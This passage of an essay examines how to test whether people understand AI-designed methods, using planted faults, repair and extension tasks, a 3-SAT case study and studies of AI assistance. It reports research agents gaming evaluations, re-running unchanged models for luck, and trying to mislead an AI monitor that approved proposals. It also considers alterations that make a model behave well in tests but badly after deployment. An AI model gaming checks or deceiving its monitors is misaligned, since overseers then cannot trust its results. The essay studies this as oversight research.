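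The trials probably understate what reviewers can do. A journal reviewer has limited time and doesn't have to list every flaw, since a couple of serious ones are enough to reject a paper. Every test paper also contained errors, so there is no rate of false alarms on sound papers to compare the results with.

### Testing safety researchers without telling them

*Preparing for Automated Alignment*, a blog post about an earlier paper by the same author, proposes a similar experiment for AI safety. Researchers would unknowingly receive faulty research outputs or a faulty model, and the experimenters would see whether the researchers caught the faults. The idea is that researchers who miss fairly simple flaws will probably miss complex ones too. A good result would be much less informative than a bad one, because researchers who catch simple flaws may still miss complex ones.

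The author now thinks the experiment mostly doesn't work in its current form, "for various reasons", and has stopped working on it, though a similar approach might still be worth testing. Other researchers had encouraged the author to study the question but were less sure that this design would answer it. The post names work by Marks and others as the nearest precedent. In that work, several teams of interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside AI models, examined a model that someone had tampered with. This tests the teams' tools more than people's ability to find a mistake in a written argument.

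There is still very little direct evidence on how many errors people find in research that an AI wrote, though there are some anecdotes from mathematics. In the first round of First Proof, AI systems tried to answer research questions from working mathematicians. According to Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*, Daniel Litt said the systems solved about eight problems and also produced "thousands and thousands of pages of garbage". Scientific American also reported that experts were questioning some credible-looking solutions almost as soon as the organisers released the answers.

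So experts can find such errors, but nobody planted a known number of them, so we can't tell how many everyone missed. Conditions for finding errors were also unusually good, because the mathematicians who graded the answers had written the questions, as *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics* (2026) notes. Someone reviewing an AI-designed alignment method has no answer of their own to compare it with.

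### What AI reviewers find

Researchers have recently run more planted-error experiments on AI reviewers than on people. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best AI system caught 71, the worst caught 30, and all the systems together caught 93. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) reports similar results for 177 errors in astrophysics papers and 180 in machine-learning papers. The two best systems caught 71 and 61 per cent of the astrophysics errors, and 77 and 81 per cent of the machine-learning errors. Two open models trained specifically to review machine-learning papers caught almost none.

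These figures aren't directly comparable with the 30 per cent that medical reviewers found, because the papers and errors were different and Litvak didn't measure false alarms. The figures do show how much an AI assistant could raise an examinee's score. As with prediction questions, examiners can try the copies on AI systems beforehand and replace any faults that the systems quickly find.

The seven errors that every system missed were all ones where Litvak had deleted something from a paper. A deletion leaves no wrong sentence behind, so a reader has to know what should be there to notice the error. In Truth-Conditional Continuation Routing, the examiner could delete the check that formatted answers obey the formatting instruction. The model would then also train on answers that ignore instructions, which is the habit those examples are supposed to prevent.

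Sometimes a fault isn't visible in the description. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) cites audits of AI-produced research on a balanced set of flawed and sound cases. Audits that used only the manuscript were right 53.7 per cent of the time, little better than guessing, while those that also used records of how the work was done were right 81.5 per cent. An examiner should therefore check that each fault can be found from the material people receive, and include code and logs if it can't.

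### Where the test falls short

An examiner has to understand a method fairly well to plant a meaningful fault in it. For example, Truth-Conditional Continuation Routing freezes the layers thought to store facts. An examiner might unfreeze them and call this a fault, but nobody has measured whether freezing them helps, so an examinee who finds no fault in the altered method could be right.

Retraining can settle cases like this one. An examiner can even alter parts without knowing what they do, then use the retraining results to decide which copies are faulty. But this only works for damage that someone can measure. If an alteration would make a much more capable model behave well in tests but badly after deployment, retraining a small model wouldn't reveal that. The examiner would have to judge the alteration by reasoning, and could be wrong for the same reasons as the examinee.

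People also search harder when they know that there is something to find. In the test above, half the copies were faulty, and six of B's seven flags were correct. If only one document in 20 were faulty and B's hit and false-alarm rates stayed the same, just 24 per cent of B's flags would be correct:

(0.05 × 0.6) / (0.05 × 0.6 + 0.95 × 0.1) = 0.24.

After enough wasted investigations, B might well flag fewer suspected faults. An organisation can get a more realistic result by occasionally putting a faulty copy into ordinary reviews, provided that staff have agreed to this in general terms. It must record every altered copy and withdraw it before anyone acts on it.

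Planted faults may also differ from the mistakes an AI would make. People tend to plant errors that people make, but Bowkis and colleagues expect AI errors to be partly unfamiliar and concentrated where reviewers are least likely to notice them. Examiners can at least copy errors that researchers have already seen AI make. *IMProofBench* (2025), a benchmark for research-level proofs, found that logical errors were the most common kind, often an unfounded assumption or a false implication. Scientific American adds that AI systems cite real results as if they were stronger than they are. The mini-paper cites research that located factual recall in the layers the method freezes. A faulty copy could claim this research proved that freezing those layers prevents any loss of knowledge.

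Real failures from the same AI would be even better than planted faults. Chen and colleagues confirmed cheating in 39 of their agents' 1,601 proposals. In ten of these, an agent had made training data that copied the format of a benchmark, and in eight it had tried to mislead the AI that approved proposals. Asking reviewers to pick out these proposals from honest ones would test them on faults that no human examiner invented. But another AI caught all 39, so the test would leave out any cheating which that AI missed.

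## Asking people to rebuild and modify the method without help

A reviewer can notice that something is wrong with a method without knowing how to fix it. Rebuilding or modifying the method demands more, because the examinee has no altered copy to react to and must decide what the method needs. The result is also easy to test, since the examiner can train a model with the examinee's version and score it.

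A working version is weaker evidence of understanding than it seems, because the examinee may have memorised the original, tried things until one worked, or had an AI do the job.

### Four tasks, from copying to redesign

| Task | What success suggests | How to succeed without understanding | How to detect that |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuild the method from memory | The examinee knows the steps and the details that make them work | Learn the description by heart | Ask which details could be different, and why |
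| Simplify it without loss | They can tell the essential parts from the rest | Delete parts at random until the score drops | Ask for a prediction before each deletion |
| Repair it after it loses a component | They know what the component was for | Try substitutes until one works | Limit the number of runs |
| Adapt it to a new constraint | They know which parts conflict with the constraint | Adjust settings until the score recovers | Test cases that the examinee couldn't tune for |

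Someone who understands Truth-Conditional Continuation Routing can work out some of the details needed to rebuild it, even if they have forgotten them, but not others. For example, the training counts only the words of the answer, not those of the prompt. They can work this out because the prompt in step 3 contains a false statement, so training on it too would teach the model to write falsehoods. But the human proposal that Chen and colleagues reprint also warns that some faster ways of computing attention corrupt the training of Gemma models. Nobody could deduce that from the idea behind the method, so the examiner should tell people about it.

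The mini-paper also omits how many examples of each kind to use, because those numbers are in the code. The examiner should supply them or accept any sensible mixture.

People have good reason to try simplifying an AI-designed method. Chen and colleagues had a language model rate the complexity of their agents' proposals, and complexity rose during the search for all ten kinds of bad behaviour. Complex methods did score higher, but mostly because they came later, when the agents had already learned what worked. Among methods from the same stage of a search, the relationship weakened or reversed. Some parts of the deception method may therefore contribute nothing. But a deletion could look harmless only because the test can't detect the damage, so before removing the formatting examples, the examinee should say which measurement would reveal a problem.

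An examiner shouldn't expect a repair to restore the original score. When Chen and colleagues let their agents use any technique against sycophancy, the best method closed 26.4 per cent of the gap. They then repeated the search with most techniques forbidden, though the agents could still train a model on target answers and to match the probabilities of a frozen copy of itself. The best result fell to 18.7 per cent, even though each search produced at least 150 proposals. They ran only one search per condition, so the size of the drop is uncertain. Still, it makes sense to judge a repair against the best one an expert or a long search can find.

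A new constraint might be that the trained model must still be able to write fiction, including a story in which Paris is the capital of Australia. The obvious answer is to add some stories that leave falsehoods uncorrected. A better answer pairs each story with a correction example that contains the same false statement and differs only in asking for a truthful continuation instead of a story. Without the pairing, the model could learn to accept falsehoods whenever a prompt shares some incidental feature with the added stories, such as a character's name. Adapting the method to a new constraint is easier than extending it to a new problem, because the original problem stays the same.

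### Turning a learned objective into a formula

People have simplified a machine-designed method in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trying actions and receiving rewards. A widely used algorithm called PPO makes successful actions more likely, but limits how much each update should change the program's behaviour. In *Discovered Policy Optimisation*, Lu, Kuba and colleagues (2022) used an automated search to design a better limit. They started with PPO's limit, added a small neural network, and adjusted the network to improve the programs it helped to train. The resulting limit worked well, but it was a network rather than a rule people could read.

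The network's output depended on two numbers. The ratio r is an action's probability after the update divided by its probability before. The advantage A measures how much better the action was than the program's usual result in that situation. This let the researchers draw the network's behaviour as a map, on which they found two main patterns:

- If an action went well, the incentive to make it more likely fades gradually. PPO removes the incentive abruptly at a fixed ratio.
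- If an action went badly, the program makes it less likely, but only up to a point. Beyond that, the network pushes the probability back up.

They then wrote a penalty f with the same two patterns:

f(r, A) = ReLU((r − 1)A − 2 tanh((r − 1)A / 2)) if A ≥ 0,

f(r, A) = ReLU(log(r)A − 0.6 tanh(log(r)A / 0.6)) if A < 0.

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and tanh almost equals its input near zero and levels off at 1 and −1. The program's objective is to maximise the average of rA − f. For a good action with A = 1, tripling its probability raises rA − f by about 1.5, but going from three to five times the old probability adds only 0.4. For a bad action with A = −1, rA − f is highest when r is about 0.56, so cutting the action's probability raises rA − f only until the probability is a little over half its old value.

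There are two ways to check a formula like this, and the first is mathematical. According to *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* (2025), a valid penalty must never be negative, must be zero if the program's behaviour doesn't change, and must have zero slope at that point. Meeting these conditions gives a theoretical guarantee that the program keeps improving. The network met them by design because, as *Discovering Temporally-Aware Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2024) explains, its inputs are all zero at r = 1 and it has no constant terms. The formula needed its own proof, which Lu and colleagues supply. ReLU rules out negative values, and at r = 1 the two terms inside it are both zero and have the same slope, so their slopes cancel.

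The other check is to run the formula. Lu and colleagues compared it with the network and PPO on simulated robot tasks, using ten random starting points for each. The formula did as well as the network and beat PPO on most tasks. The search had used only one of these tasks, and the researchers kept the settings chosen for PPO, so tuning is unlikely to explain the result. Programs also kept trying a wider range of actions than under PPO, a side effect the formula shared with the network.

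The map also showed sharp spikes near r = 1. Lu and colleagues tried adding them to the formula, found they didn't help, and left them out. Someone merely copying the network's shape would have had no reason to leave them out.

All this is strong evidence that the researchers understood what the network did, but weaker evidence that they knew why it helped. They suggest that the wider range of actions allows better exploration, which fits the measurements, but they didn't test that explanation separately. They also warn that the method could depend on details of the PPO code they built on.

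The case was also unusually favourable because Lu and colleagues kept the number of inputs small, partly so that they could analyse the result. Nobody can draw Truth-Conditional Continuation Routing as a map of two numbers, so anyone simplifying it has to reason about what each kind of training example does.

### Ruling out luck and trial and error

Chen and colleagues confirmed cheating in 39 proposals. In 26 of them, an agent had re-run an unchanged model in the hope of a better score, which one agent described as "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". People can do the same without meaning to cheat, by re-running a version because its score was disappointing.

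Suppose a method's scores across repeated runs follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 3 points. On average, the best of three runs will be 2.5 points above the method's true score, the best of ten 4.6 points and the best of a hundred 7.5 points. The examiner should therefore rerun the final version several times and use the average, instead of accepting the examinee's best result.

Fresh runs don't help if the examinee found a working version by blind search. Suppose a repair involves five yes-or-no choices, and only one of the 32 combinations works. Someone who tries three different combinations at random has a 3 in 32 chance of finding it, or about 9 per cent. If each training run takes half an hour, the same person could try all 32 in 16 hours on a single chip. Quick experiments help an examiner settle a question, but they also mean that the examiner has to limit the examinee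 to a few runs.

Before each run, the examinee should write down what they are changing, why, and what they expect to happen. Each note should apply to one exact version of the code. Chen and colleagues' system had a similar rule for the agents. Approval to train covered only the code that the monitor had read, so any edit required a new approval.

These notes are often more informative than the final score. If the trained model contradicts true statements, someone who understands the method might check whether the true and false examples still match. Someone who doesn't might lower the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the model, and hope that helps. But experts also adjust settings by trial and error. The researcher who wrote the human proposal against deception called the suggested training settings "starting values to tune". Tuning therefore shouldn't affect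 an examinee's marks.

### A worked repair

Suppose the examinee can no longer use the lists of common facts behind the planted statements, and has to restore steps 3 and 4 of Truth-Conditional Continuation Routing using SciQ instead, a public collection of science questions. Each question comes with a right answer, wrong answers and a supporting text. The examinee gets the rest of the code, two hours to write a plan, and three training runs.

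A good way to start is to replace the correct answer in the supporting text with a wrong one, as the human proposal also does. For example, "Mercury is the planet closest to the Sun" becomes "Venus is the planet closest to the Sun". This gives a matching pair of sentences, one true and one false.

The old lists also had the less obvious benefit that the model's own answers were usually right, because even a small model can name most well-known capitals. The model will get more of the science questions wrong, and training would reinforce those mistakes, just as it would reinforce the answer that Istanbul is the capital of Turkey. The examinee should drop the questions the model gets wrong.

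In the original method, each answer appears in both true and false statements, as "Paris" does when it is right for France and wrong for Australia. But some of SciQ's wrong answers may appear only in false statements, and the model could then learn to object to certain words. Swapping right answers between similar questions would prevent this. Nobody has measured whether the problem matters, so this point is worth only one mark.

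| What the examiner looks for | Marks |
|---|---|
| The true and false statements in each pair are identical apart from the answer | 2 |
| The targets use the model's own unpressured answers | 2 |
| The plan drops questions that the model gets wrong, and explains why the old lists had less need of this | 2 |
| The same answers appear in true and false statements | 1 |
| The examinee says before the first run which result would show that the repair had failed | 2 |
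| The repaired method does about as well as the original in fresh runs | 1 |

For the last two rows, the examiner can plant new true and false statements. The score is the share of false statements that the trained model corrects minus the share of true ones that it contradicts, so a model that contradicts everything scores zero.

Only one mark depends on how well the repair works. An examinee who matches the pairs properly but uses SciQ's published answers as targets, and does nothing else on the list, gets 3 out of 10 even if the trained model does well. The model may do well partly because it has learned some science, but the method no longer trains it to stick to its own answers. An examinee who does everything else right but ends up with a model that performs badly gets 9, and the examiner should look for a bug or a mistake in the marking scheme.

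### Testing understanding, not programming

Researchers who study how programmers understand code have long used similar tasks, but they haven't settled on a standard test. *40 Years of Designing Code Comprehension Experiments* (Wyrich, Bogner and Wagner, 2022) reviewed 95 experiments published between 1979 and 2019. It found that their designs varied greatly, and that there was little basic research on how the choice of design affects the results or whether different experiments are comparable. Researchers therefore can't tell which method people understand better if one group rebuilds an AI-designed method and another repairs a human-designed one, so both groups need the same kind of task.

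In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) ran into several practical problems while preparing an experiment on how programmers learn a new library (a collection of ready-made code). For their test, they drew four types of question from a review of computer science teaching: finding bugs, reading code, writing code and explaining concepts. They left out writing code because small syntax mistakes would have affected the scores. Syntax still caused trouble in a pilot study, where only 60 per cent of the people working without AI finished both tasks in time. Recordings showed several of them struggling with ordinary Python unrelated to the library.

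A reviewer of an alignment method could fail a rebuilding task for the same reason. To avoid this, the examinee could write a detailed plan for a programmer to turn into code, much as Chen and colleagues did with the proposals from human researchers. The programmer should record every gap they had to fill, because otherwise the programmer's own understanding may count toward the examinee's score.

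In another pilot, people worked out answers by scrolling to code in other questions. Shen and Tamkin fixed this by splitting the quiz across several pages. An examiner who sets both a rebuilding task and a repair task should likewise collect the rebuilt version before handing out the repair task, because the code to be repaired would show most of what people have to rebuild.

### When an AI does the work

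In the main experiment, 52 programmers who regularly used Python attempted two tasks with Trio, a library for running several operations at once. None of them had used Trio before. One task was to write a timer that prints each passing second while other functions run, and the other was to retrieve records and handle missing ones. Everyone had written instructions, web search and up to 35 minutes. A randomly chosen half also had a chat assistant based on GPT-4o, which could write complete solutions to both tasks. Afterwards, everyone took a 14-question quiz without AI.

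All 26 people with the assistant finished the second task, while four of the 26 without it did not. The group with the assistant wasn't significantly faster. It averaged 50 per cent on the quiz, compared with 67 per cent for the other group, according to Anthropic's summary. Shen and Tamkin give the difference as 4.15 marks out of 27, which is about 15 percentage points rather than 17. A gap this large would be unlikely if the assistant had no effect (p = 0.01).

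The gap was widest on questions about finding bugs. People without the assistant ran into a median of three errors during the tasks, compared with one for people who had it, and Shen and Tamkin think fixing those errors taught them a lot. This is plausible, though the experiment didn't vary the number of errors separately from access to the assistant.

Averages hide large differences between people who used the assistant. Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and identified six ways of working.

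| How people used the assistant | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Started with questions, then handed over the work | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
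| Had it repeatedly fix or check their code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |

People in the top three rows scored about as well as the group without AI, or better. But the groups are tiny, and people chose how to use the assistant. Those who asked about concepts may have been more curious or better programmers to begin with, so the table doesn't prove that asking such questions would have helped the others.

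For an examiner, the important comparison is between the quiz and the finished task. Everyone with the assistant completed both tasks, whether they went on to score well or badly. How much a finished task says about understanding depends on the ratio

P(finishes | understands) / P(finishes | doesn't understand).

If an assistant can do the whole job, both probabilities are close to 1, and so is the ratio. A finished task then provides almost no evidence about whether the person understands the method. Current AI agents need less input from the user than a 2024 chat assistant did, so the problem has probably become worse.

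AI help doesn't always reduce learning. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) cites a trial with about a thousand school pupils in which a GPT-4 tutor raised scores on practice problems by 48 per cent but lowered scores on a later exam without AI by 17 per cent. In contrast, Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, found that students who had access to AI while reading up on an unfamiliar topic and writing an essay about it scored 0.27 standard deviations higher on a test they took without it. The advantage was still there a week later. One possible reason is that these students were using AI to learn about a topic, whereas the programmers were told to finish as fast as they could. An examiner therefore can't assume that people who worked with an AI understand less, but can't judge how much they understand from the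 finished work either.

Researchers who ban the use of AI need to check that participants comply. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot, 35 per cent of the no-AI group used AI anyway. In the second, about 25 per cent still did so after an explicit warning. Shen and Tamkin then moved to a platform that allowed screen recording and used the recordings to confirm that people were following the rule.

If reviewers normally work with an AI, the examiner can let them use one for the modification and then question them about their own version without the AI. The examiner might ask why they dropped certain questions from SciQ, or what would happen if they put them back. In the programming experiment, the two people who had the assistant write their code and then asked it questions about the code handed in much the same work as the four who only pasted in its code. The two scored 86 per cent on the quiz,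 and the four scored 39 per cent.

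## Asking people to extend the method to new problems

An extension applies the method to a problem that the AI didn't solve, or gets more out of the method than the AI did. Researchers often treat this as the strongest sign of understanding. This is reasonable because there is no model answer to memorise, and the examinee has to know which parts of the method depend on the old problem. Adapting a method to a new constraint is a weaker test because the problem stays the same, so the examinee can reuse the original design wherever the constraint doesn't interfere. For example, someone who thinks of binary search as halving the remaining possibilities has a reason to try it on a faulty computer program, while someone who thinks of it as a procedure for alphabetical lists does not.

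But people can also extend a method by taking its result as given and building on it, by handing the work to an AI, or by searching until something works. They have done all three with AI-designed algorithms.

### A hypothesis that two AI systems refuted

In the 3-SAT problem, a computer gets n variables that can each be true or false, and a list of clauses such as "x is true, or y is false, or z is true". Each clause mentions at most three variables. The computer has to decide whether some assignment of values satisfies every clause. Trying all the assignments takes about 2^n steps. Researchers had found algorithms that take about 1.31^n steps, but these still need about 31 per cent more time for each extra variable.

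In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which is that nobody can push that percentage arbitrarily close to zero. More exactly, there is a constant ε > 0 such that no algorithm solves every 3-SAT problem in O(2^(εn)) steps. The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026) describes the hypothesis as the claim that computers must try nearly every possible answer, but the hypothesis is weaker, because it allows large savings as long as the time still grows exponentially.

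Nobody had proved the hypothesis, but researchers used it to argue that many other problems are hard. For example, if a fast algorithm for some scheduling problem would also give one for 3-SAT, and 3-SAT has none, then the scheduling problem has none either. Anthropic estimates that more than 800 papers assume the hypothesis, according to Geekweek's *Sztuczna inteligencja obaliła słynną hipotezę. Matematycy łapią się za głowy*.

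On 26 October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each announced that one of their models had refuted it. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, give the running time of the new algorithms as

2^(O(n log log n / √(log n))).

If we ignore the constant hidden in the O, each variable adds log log n / √(log n) to the exponent. With base-2 logarithms, this is 0.66 for n = 2^100, 0.13 for n = 2^10,000 and 0.02 for n = 2^1,000,000. It eventually falls below any fixed ε, which refutes the hypothesis, but it does so only for formulas far too large to write down.

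Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial* reports that OpenAI's model found its proof on 16 October and that OpenAI checked it in Lean the next day. The Lean version proves a slightly weaker time bound than the paper does but still refutes the hypothesis, according to Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času*. Anthropic said its model had reached its own proof on the same day, and also published a Lean version.

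Impagliazzo and Paturi agreed to organise an independent review with Ryan Williams of MIT, who had long doubted the hypothesis. According to Enter.co, they wrote that no one should take their participation as certification, and asked OpenAI for all its raw data, which the company agreed to publish. In the meantime, Brunner and colleagues state without qualification that the hypothesis is false, but *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]* (2026), from November, still refers to "reported" algorithms and marks a consequence of OpenAI's theorem as conditional.

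Impagliazzo's regret was more about understanding than correctness. He told AFP, in an interview printed by The Standard, that he would have "much preferred it to be discovered by a human who could explain" their thinking. Geekweek reports that a team of three scientists spent ten days making OpenAI's proof more readable before its release, but at that point nobody had fully analysed all the material from the two companies.

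### How the algorithm saves time

*Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (Majdoddin, 2026) gives one of the clearest short accounts of Anthropic's algorithm. The algorithm turns the formula into a network of K nodes in which every two nodes share some bits. Each node is like a batch of clauses, and the shared bits are like the variables that two batches have in common. A table at each node records which values of its bits satisfy its clauses. To count the satisfying assignments, the algorithm has to multiply the matching table entries for every setting of the bits and add up the products.

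Done directly, this is as slow as trying every assignment. The algorithm therefore gives each node its own copy of the bits it shares, adds a test that the two copies are equal, and rewrites the tests as sums. For single bits x and y, the simplest identity of this kind is

[x = y] = ½ (1 + (−1)^x (−1)^y),

where the bracket is 1 if the bits are equal and 0 if they aren't. In each term on the right, x and y sit in separate factors, so the computer can deal with the two nodes separately. But each test has become two terms, so rewriting one bit at a time saves nothing. Anthropic's algorithm uses more elaborate identities that rewrite the tests on many edges together. It can then evaluate each term in whatever order is cheapest for that term. Afterwards it merges groups of nodes and applies the same procedure to the merged network.

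Each level of this procedure squares K, the number of nodes the algorithm can handle, and divides the running-time exponent per shared bit by √2. For example, two levels take K from 16 to 256 to 65,536. The base-2 logarithm of K then quadruples from 4 to 16, while the exponent halves. The exponent is therefore proportional to 1/√(log K), which explains the square root in the running time.

A reader who understands this can answer questions about algorithms that don't exist yet. For example, if each level halved the exponent, the exponent would be proportional to 1/log K, and the running time for a formula with m clauses would improve from 2^(O(m/√(log m))) to 2^(O(m/log m)).

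### Building on the result alone

The news alarmed people who had spent years proving results that assume the hypothesis. Daniel Lokshtanov of the University of California, Santa Barbara, said that around 50 of his papers might become irrelevant or need another look, according to NDTV's *AI May Have Disproved A 27-Year-Old Computer Science Theory*.

Brunner and colleagues, who publish as the MIT Hardness Group, show that many such results still hold, with small changes, under an older and weaker assumption, the Satisfiability Hypothesis, which Stearns and Hunt proposed in 1990. For 3-SAT, it amounts to the claim that no algorithm runs in O(2^(n^(1−ε))) steps for any fixed ε > 0. The new algorithms are far too slow to refute the hypothesis, because they divide the exponent n by only roughly √(log n). Refuting it would require dividing n by n^ε, which eventually becomes much larger than √(log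 n) even if ε is 0.01.

They then work out what the weaker assumption still implies. Suppose someone can quickly translate a 3-SAT formula of size s into an instance of another problem of size s². Under the old hypothesis, that problem has no algorithm that takes 2^(o(√L)) steps on inputs of length L. The weaker assumption rules out only algorithms that take 2^(O(L^(1/2−ε))) steps, but the difference hardly matters for most purposes.

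Brunner and colleagues use only the running time from the AI systems' work. Their argument would still hold if a person had reached the same running time by a completely different method. The paper shows a firm grasp of what follows from the result, and anyone relying on the result needs that too. But someone who knew nothing about how the algorithms work could have written it.

### Working inside the proof

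*Circuit Lower Bounds for Extended Gate Bases from Subexponential Counting* (Wu and Wang, 2026) contains both kinds of work. Researchers can sometimes turn a fast counting algorithm into a proof that certain problems need large circuits, and Wu and Wang do this for two types of circuit.

For the first type, Wu and Wang show that the number they need is the difference between two ordinary 3-SAT counts, and they apply Anthropic's theorem unchanged to both. For the second, they need a theorem from an appendix to OpenAI's paper, but in a different number system. The argument divides by the differences between certain chosen numbers. In arithmetic modulo a power of two, only odd numbers have inverses, and among any three whole numbers at least two have an even difference. A gate with d inputs needs d + 1 numbers, so Wu and Wang move to a larger system that has enough suitable ones. Knowing only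 the theorem's statement would not have been enough for this, because they had to check that each step of OpenAI's proof still holds in the new system.

Majdoddin goes further into the mechanism. An algorithm that is faster on large enough formulas can still be slower on every formula that anyone will ever meet, so Majdoddin asked how large a formula has to be before Anthropic's proven bound is better than those of the best earlier algorithms. For formulas with as many clauses as variables, this crossover point was about 2^33858 clauses. He reduced it to about 2^420 by choosing the smallest groups of nodes that the proof allows, replacing exhaustive search at the bottom level with a faster method, and counting the shared bits exactly instead of estimating them. This is a huge improvement, but the crossover point is still far too large to matter in practice, since 2^420 is about 10^126 and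 the observable universe has only about 10^80 atoms. For 3-SAT in general, his estimate of the crossover point fell from 2^(2.2 × 10^12) to 2^(8.6 × 10^9) variables.

The most interesting part of the paper explains why the numbers stay so large. Majdoddin proves that no algorithm with this grid-like design can get the exponent per shared bit below 1/log₂ K, the rate that halving at every level would give. So in his model, no such algorithm can be worth using for general 3-SAT with fewer than about 2^6000 variables, however well someone chooses its constants. Doing better would take a new kind of building block that connects three or more groups of nodes at once, and he argues that even this might not be enough.

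Improving a method, proving how far that kind of improvement can go, and saying what would have to change to go further demonstrates understanding about as well as anything could, but here it is unclear whose understanding it demonstrates. Majdoddin states that Anthropic's models Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 searched the literature, developed the proofs, wrote and ran the code, drafted the text and checked it against the sources. He chose the research questions, picked among the directions the models proposed and decided on every statement. He may understand all of it, but the paper could look much the same if he didn't, so it can't show that he does. The original algorithm also came from Claude, since Wu and Wang cite its author as "Claude (Anthropic)", so this may be a case of an AI extending a method that a closely related model designed.

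Other people made smaller calculations of the same kind. In a note of 29 October, Tulsyan independently arrived at 2^33858 clauses for the original algorithm. Szeider calculated that with five clauses per variable, the algorithm beats exhaustive search only when there are at least 2^275616 clauses, and Majdoddin's model gives exactly the same figure. This agreement is good evidence that the arithmetic is right. Tulsyan and Majdoddin disagree about whether OpenAI's second proof needs a condition that its text mentions. An examiner who wants a hard question about that proof could ask whether the condition is needed.

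### Knowing where the method stops

A person who understands a method should also know which problems it won't help with. One example is the k × k Clique problem, which has k rows of k points, with lines between some of the points. It asks whether one can pick a point from each row so that every two picked points have a line between them. Trying all the choices takes k^k = 2^(k log k) steps. Because a computer can translate this problem into 3-SAT, one might reasonably expect the new algorithms to speed it up.

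*Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]* points out that the direct translations don't work because they produce either too many variables or clauses that grow with k. Using one variable for each point gives k² variables. Dividing k² by something like √(log k) still leaves far more than k log k, so the supposed shortcut is slower than trying everything. Numbering the points in each row with log k bits takes only k log k variables, but ruling out a pair of points then takes a clause with about 2 log k variables instead of three. Anthropic's bound for clauses of width w has a factor of w² in the exponent, which here is about 4(log k)² and far outweighs the saving.

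There is an exception if fewer than about k√(log k) pairs of rows contain two points without a line between them. Each such pair adds about log k shared bits to the network, so the total is less than about k(log k)^(3/2) bits. OpenAI's theorem, if correct, divides this total by √(log k), giving less than k log k.

Someone who has only heard that AI found a faster algorithm for 3-SAT would probably get the general case wrong. Getting it right requires reading the theorem closely, especially how the running time depends on clause width, but doesn't require studying the proof. Deriving Majdoddin's limit, however, requires knowing how each level of the algorithm works.

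### Beating AlphaTensor by random search

An extension can also succeed when nobody, human or AI, can explain why the original method works. The best example comes from matrix multiplication. Matrices are rectangular tables of numbers, and the schoolbook way to multiply two 5 × 5 matrices uses 125 multiplications. Other schemes need fewer because they multiply sums of entries and combine the products. In October 2022 Google DeepMind presented AlphaTensor, a program that treats the search for such schemes as a game. For arithmetic in which 1 + 1 = 0, it found a scheme for 5 × 5 matrices with 96 multiplications, two fewer than the previous record.

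Within days, the mathematicians Manuel Kauers and Jakob Moosbauer had a scheme with 95. They started from AlphaTensor's scheme and changed it step by step, using a technique that they described later that year in *Flip Graphs for Matrix Multiplication*. Every multiplication in a scheme takes a sum a of entries from the first matrix and a sum b from the second, and adds their product to some set of positions c in the result. Suppose two multiplications share the same a:

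a × b, added to c, and a × b′, added to c′.

One can replace them with

a × (b + b′), added to c, and a × b′, added to c′ and subtracted from c.

The result is the same, because the extra a × b′ in c cancels out. The number of multiplications is also the same, but the sums are different. After enough of these random changes, two multiplications may share both a and b. One multiplication can then replace both, which makes the scheme shorter.

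This extended an AI's work, and it took people who knew the subject well. But the procedure doesn't use whatever makes AlphaTensor's scheme good. It would run the same way on any other scheme with 96 multiplications, and it gives no reason to expect one with fewer multiplications nearby. Kauers and Moosbauer didn't claim otherwise. They hadn't tried to understand AlphaTensor's scheme, so an examiner couldn't take the improved record as proof that they did.

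### What a valid test needs

An extension can be evidence that a person understands a method only if it uses the method's mechanism. We can check this by imagining the method replaced with a sealed box that performs equally well, and asking whether the extension would still work. The extension in the MIT Hardness Group's paper would, so it isn't evidence that the group understands the mechanism. Wu and Wang's second result passes the check because they had to change something inside the method to get it.

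People also have to work without the AI that designed the method, and without any other AI that could read the description and do the thinking for them, because work completed with an assistant is weak evidence of what the person has learned.

Third, the examinee should state beforehand which problem they will try, what will carry over from the method, what has to change, and which result would count as failure. Otherwise they can search blindly, as in a repair task, and then explain whatever worked.

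For the same reason, a test must count failed attempts as well as successful ones. Published papers are a poor guide to how often people fail, because researchers mostly write up the attempts that worked. Nobody knows, for example, how many people tried to extend the 3-SAT algorithms and gave up. In a test, the examiner can record every attempt. An examinee who correctly predicts that an extension will fail, and why, should get as much credit as one whose extension works.

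These precautions can make a success much stronger evidence of understanding. Suppose, for illustration, that 30 per cent of people who understand a method can extend it to a given problem, but only 2 per cent of people who don't understand it can. A success then multiplies the odds that a person understands the method by 0.30/0.02 = 15. If unlimited attempts or help from an AI assistant raised those figures to 40 and 20 per cent, a success would only double the odds.

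Even in a well-run test, failure is weak evidence that someone doesn't understand the method. With the first pair of figures, it multiplies the odds that they understand by 0.70/0.98, or about 0.7. Many people understand a proof but never think of a new use for it, and sometimes no extension exists. If Majdoddin's limit is correct, an examiner who asked for a practical 3-SAT algorithm of the same design would fail everyone. It therefore makes sense to use problems that at least one expert has already solved by extending the method, and to keep those solutions secret.

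This makes extension a poor choice as the only test. It can identify people who understand a method very well, but prediction and planted faults are better for distinguishing levels of understanding among everyone else.

### An extension of the honesty method

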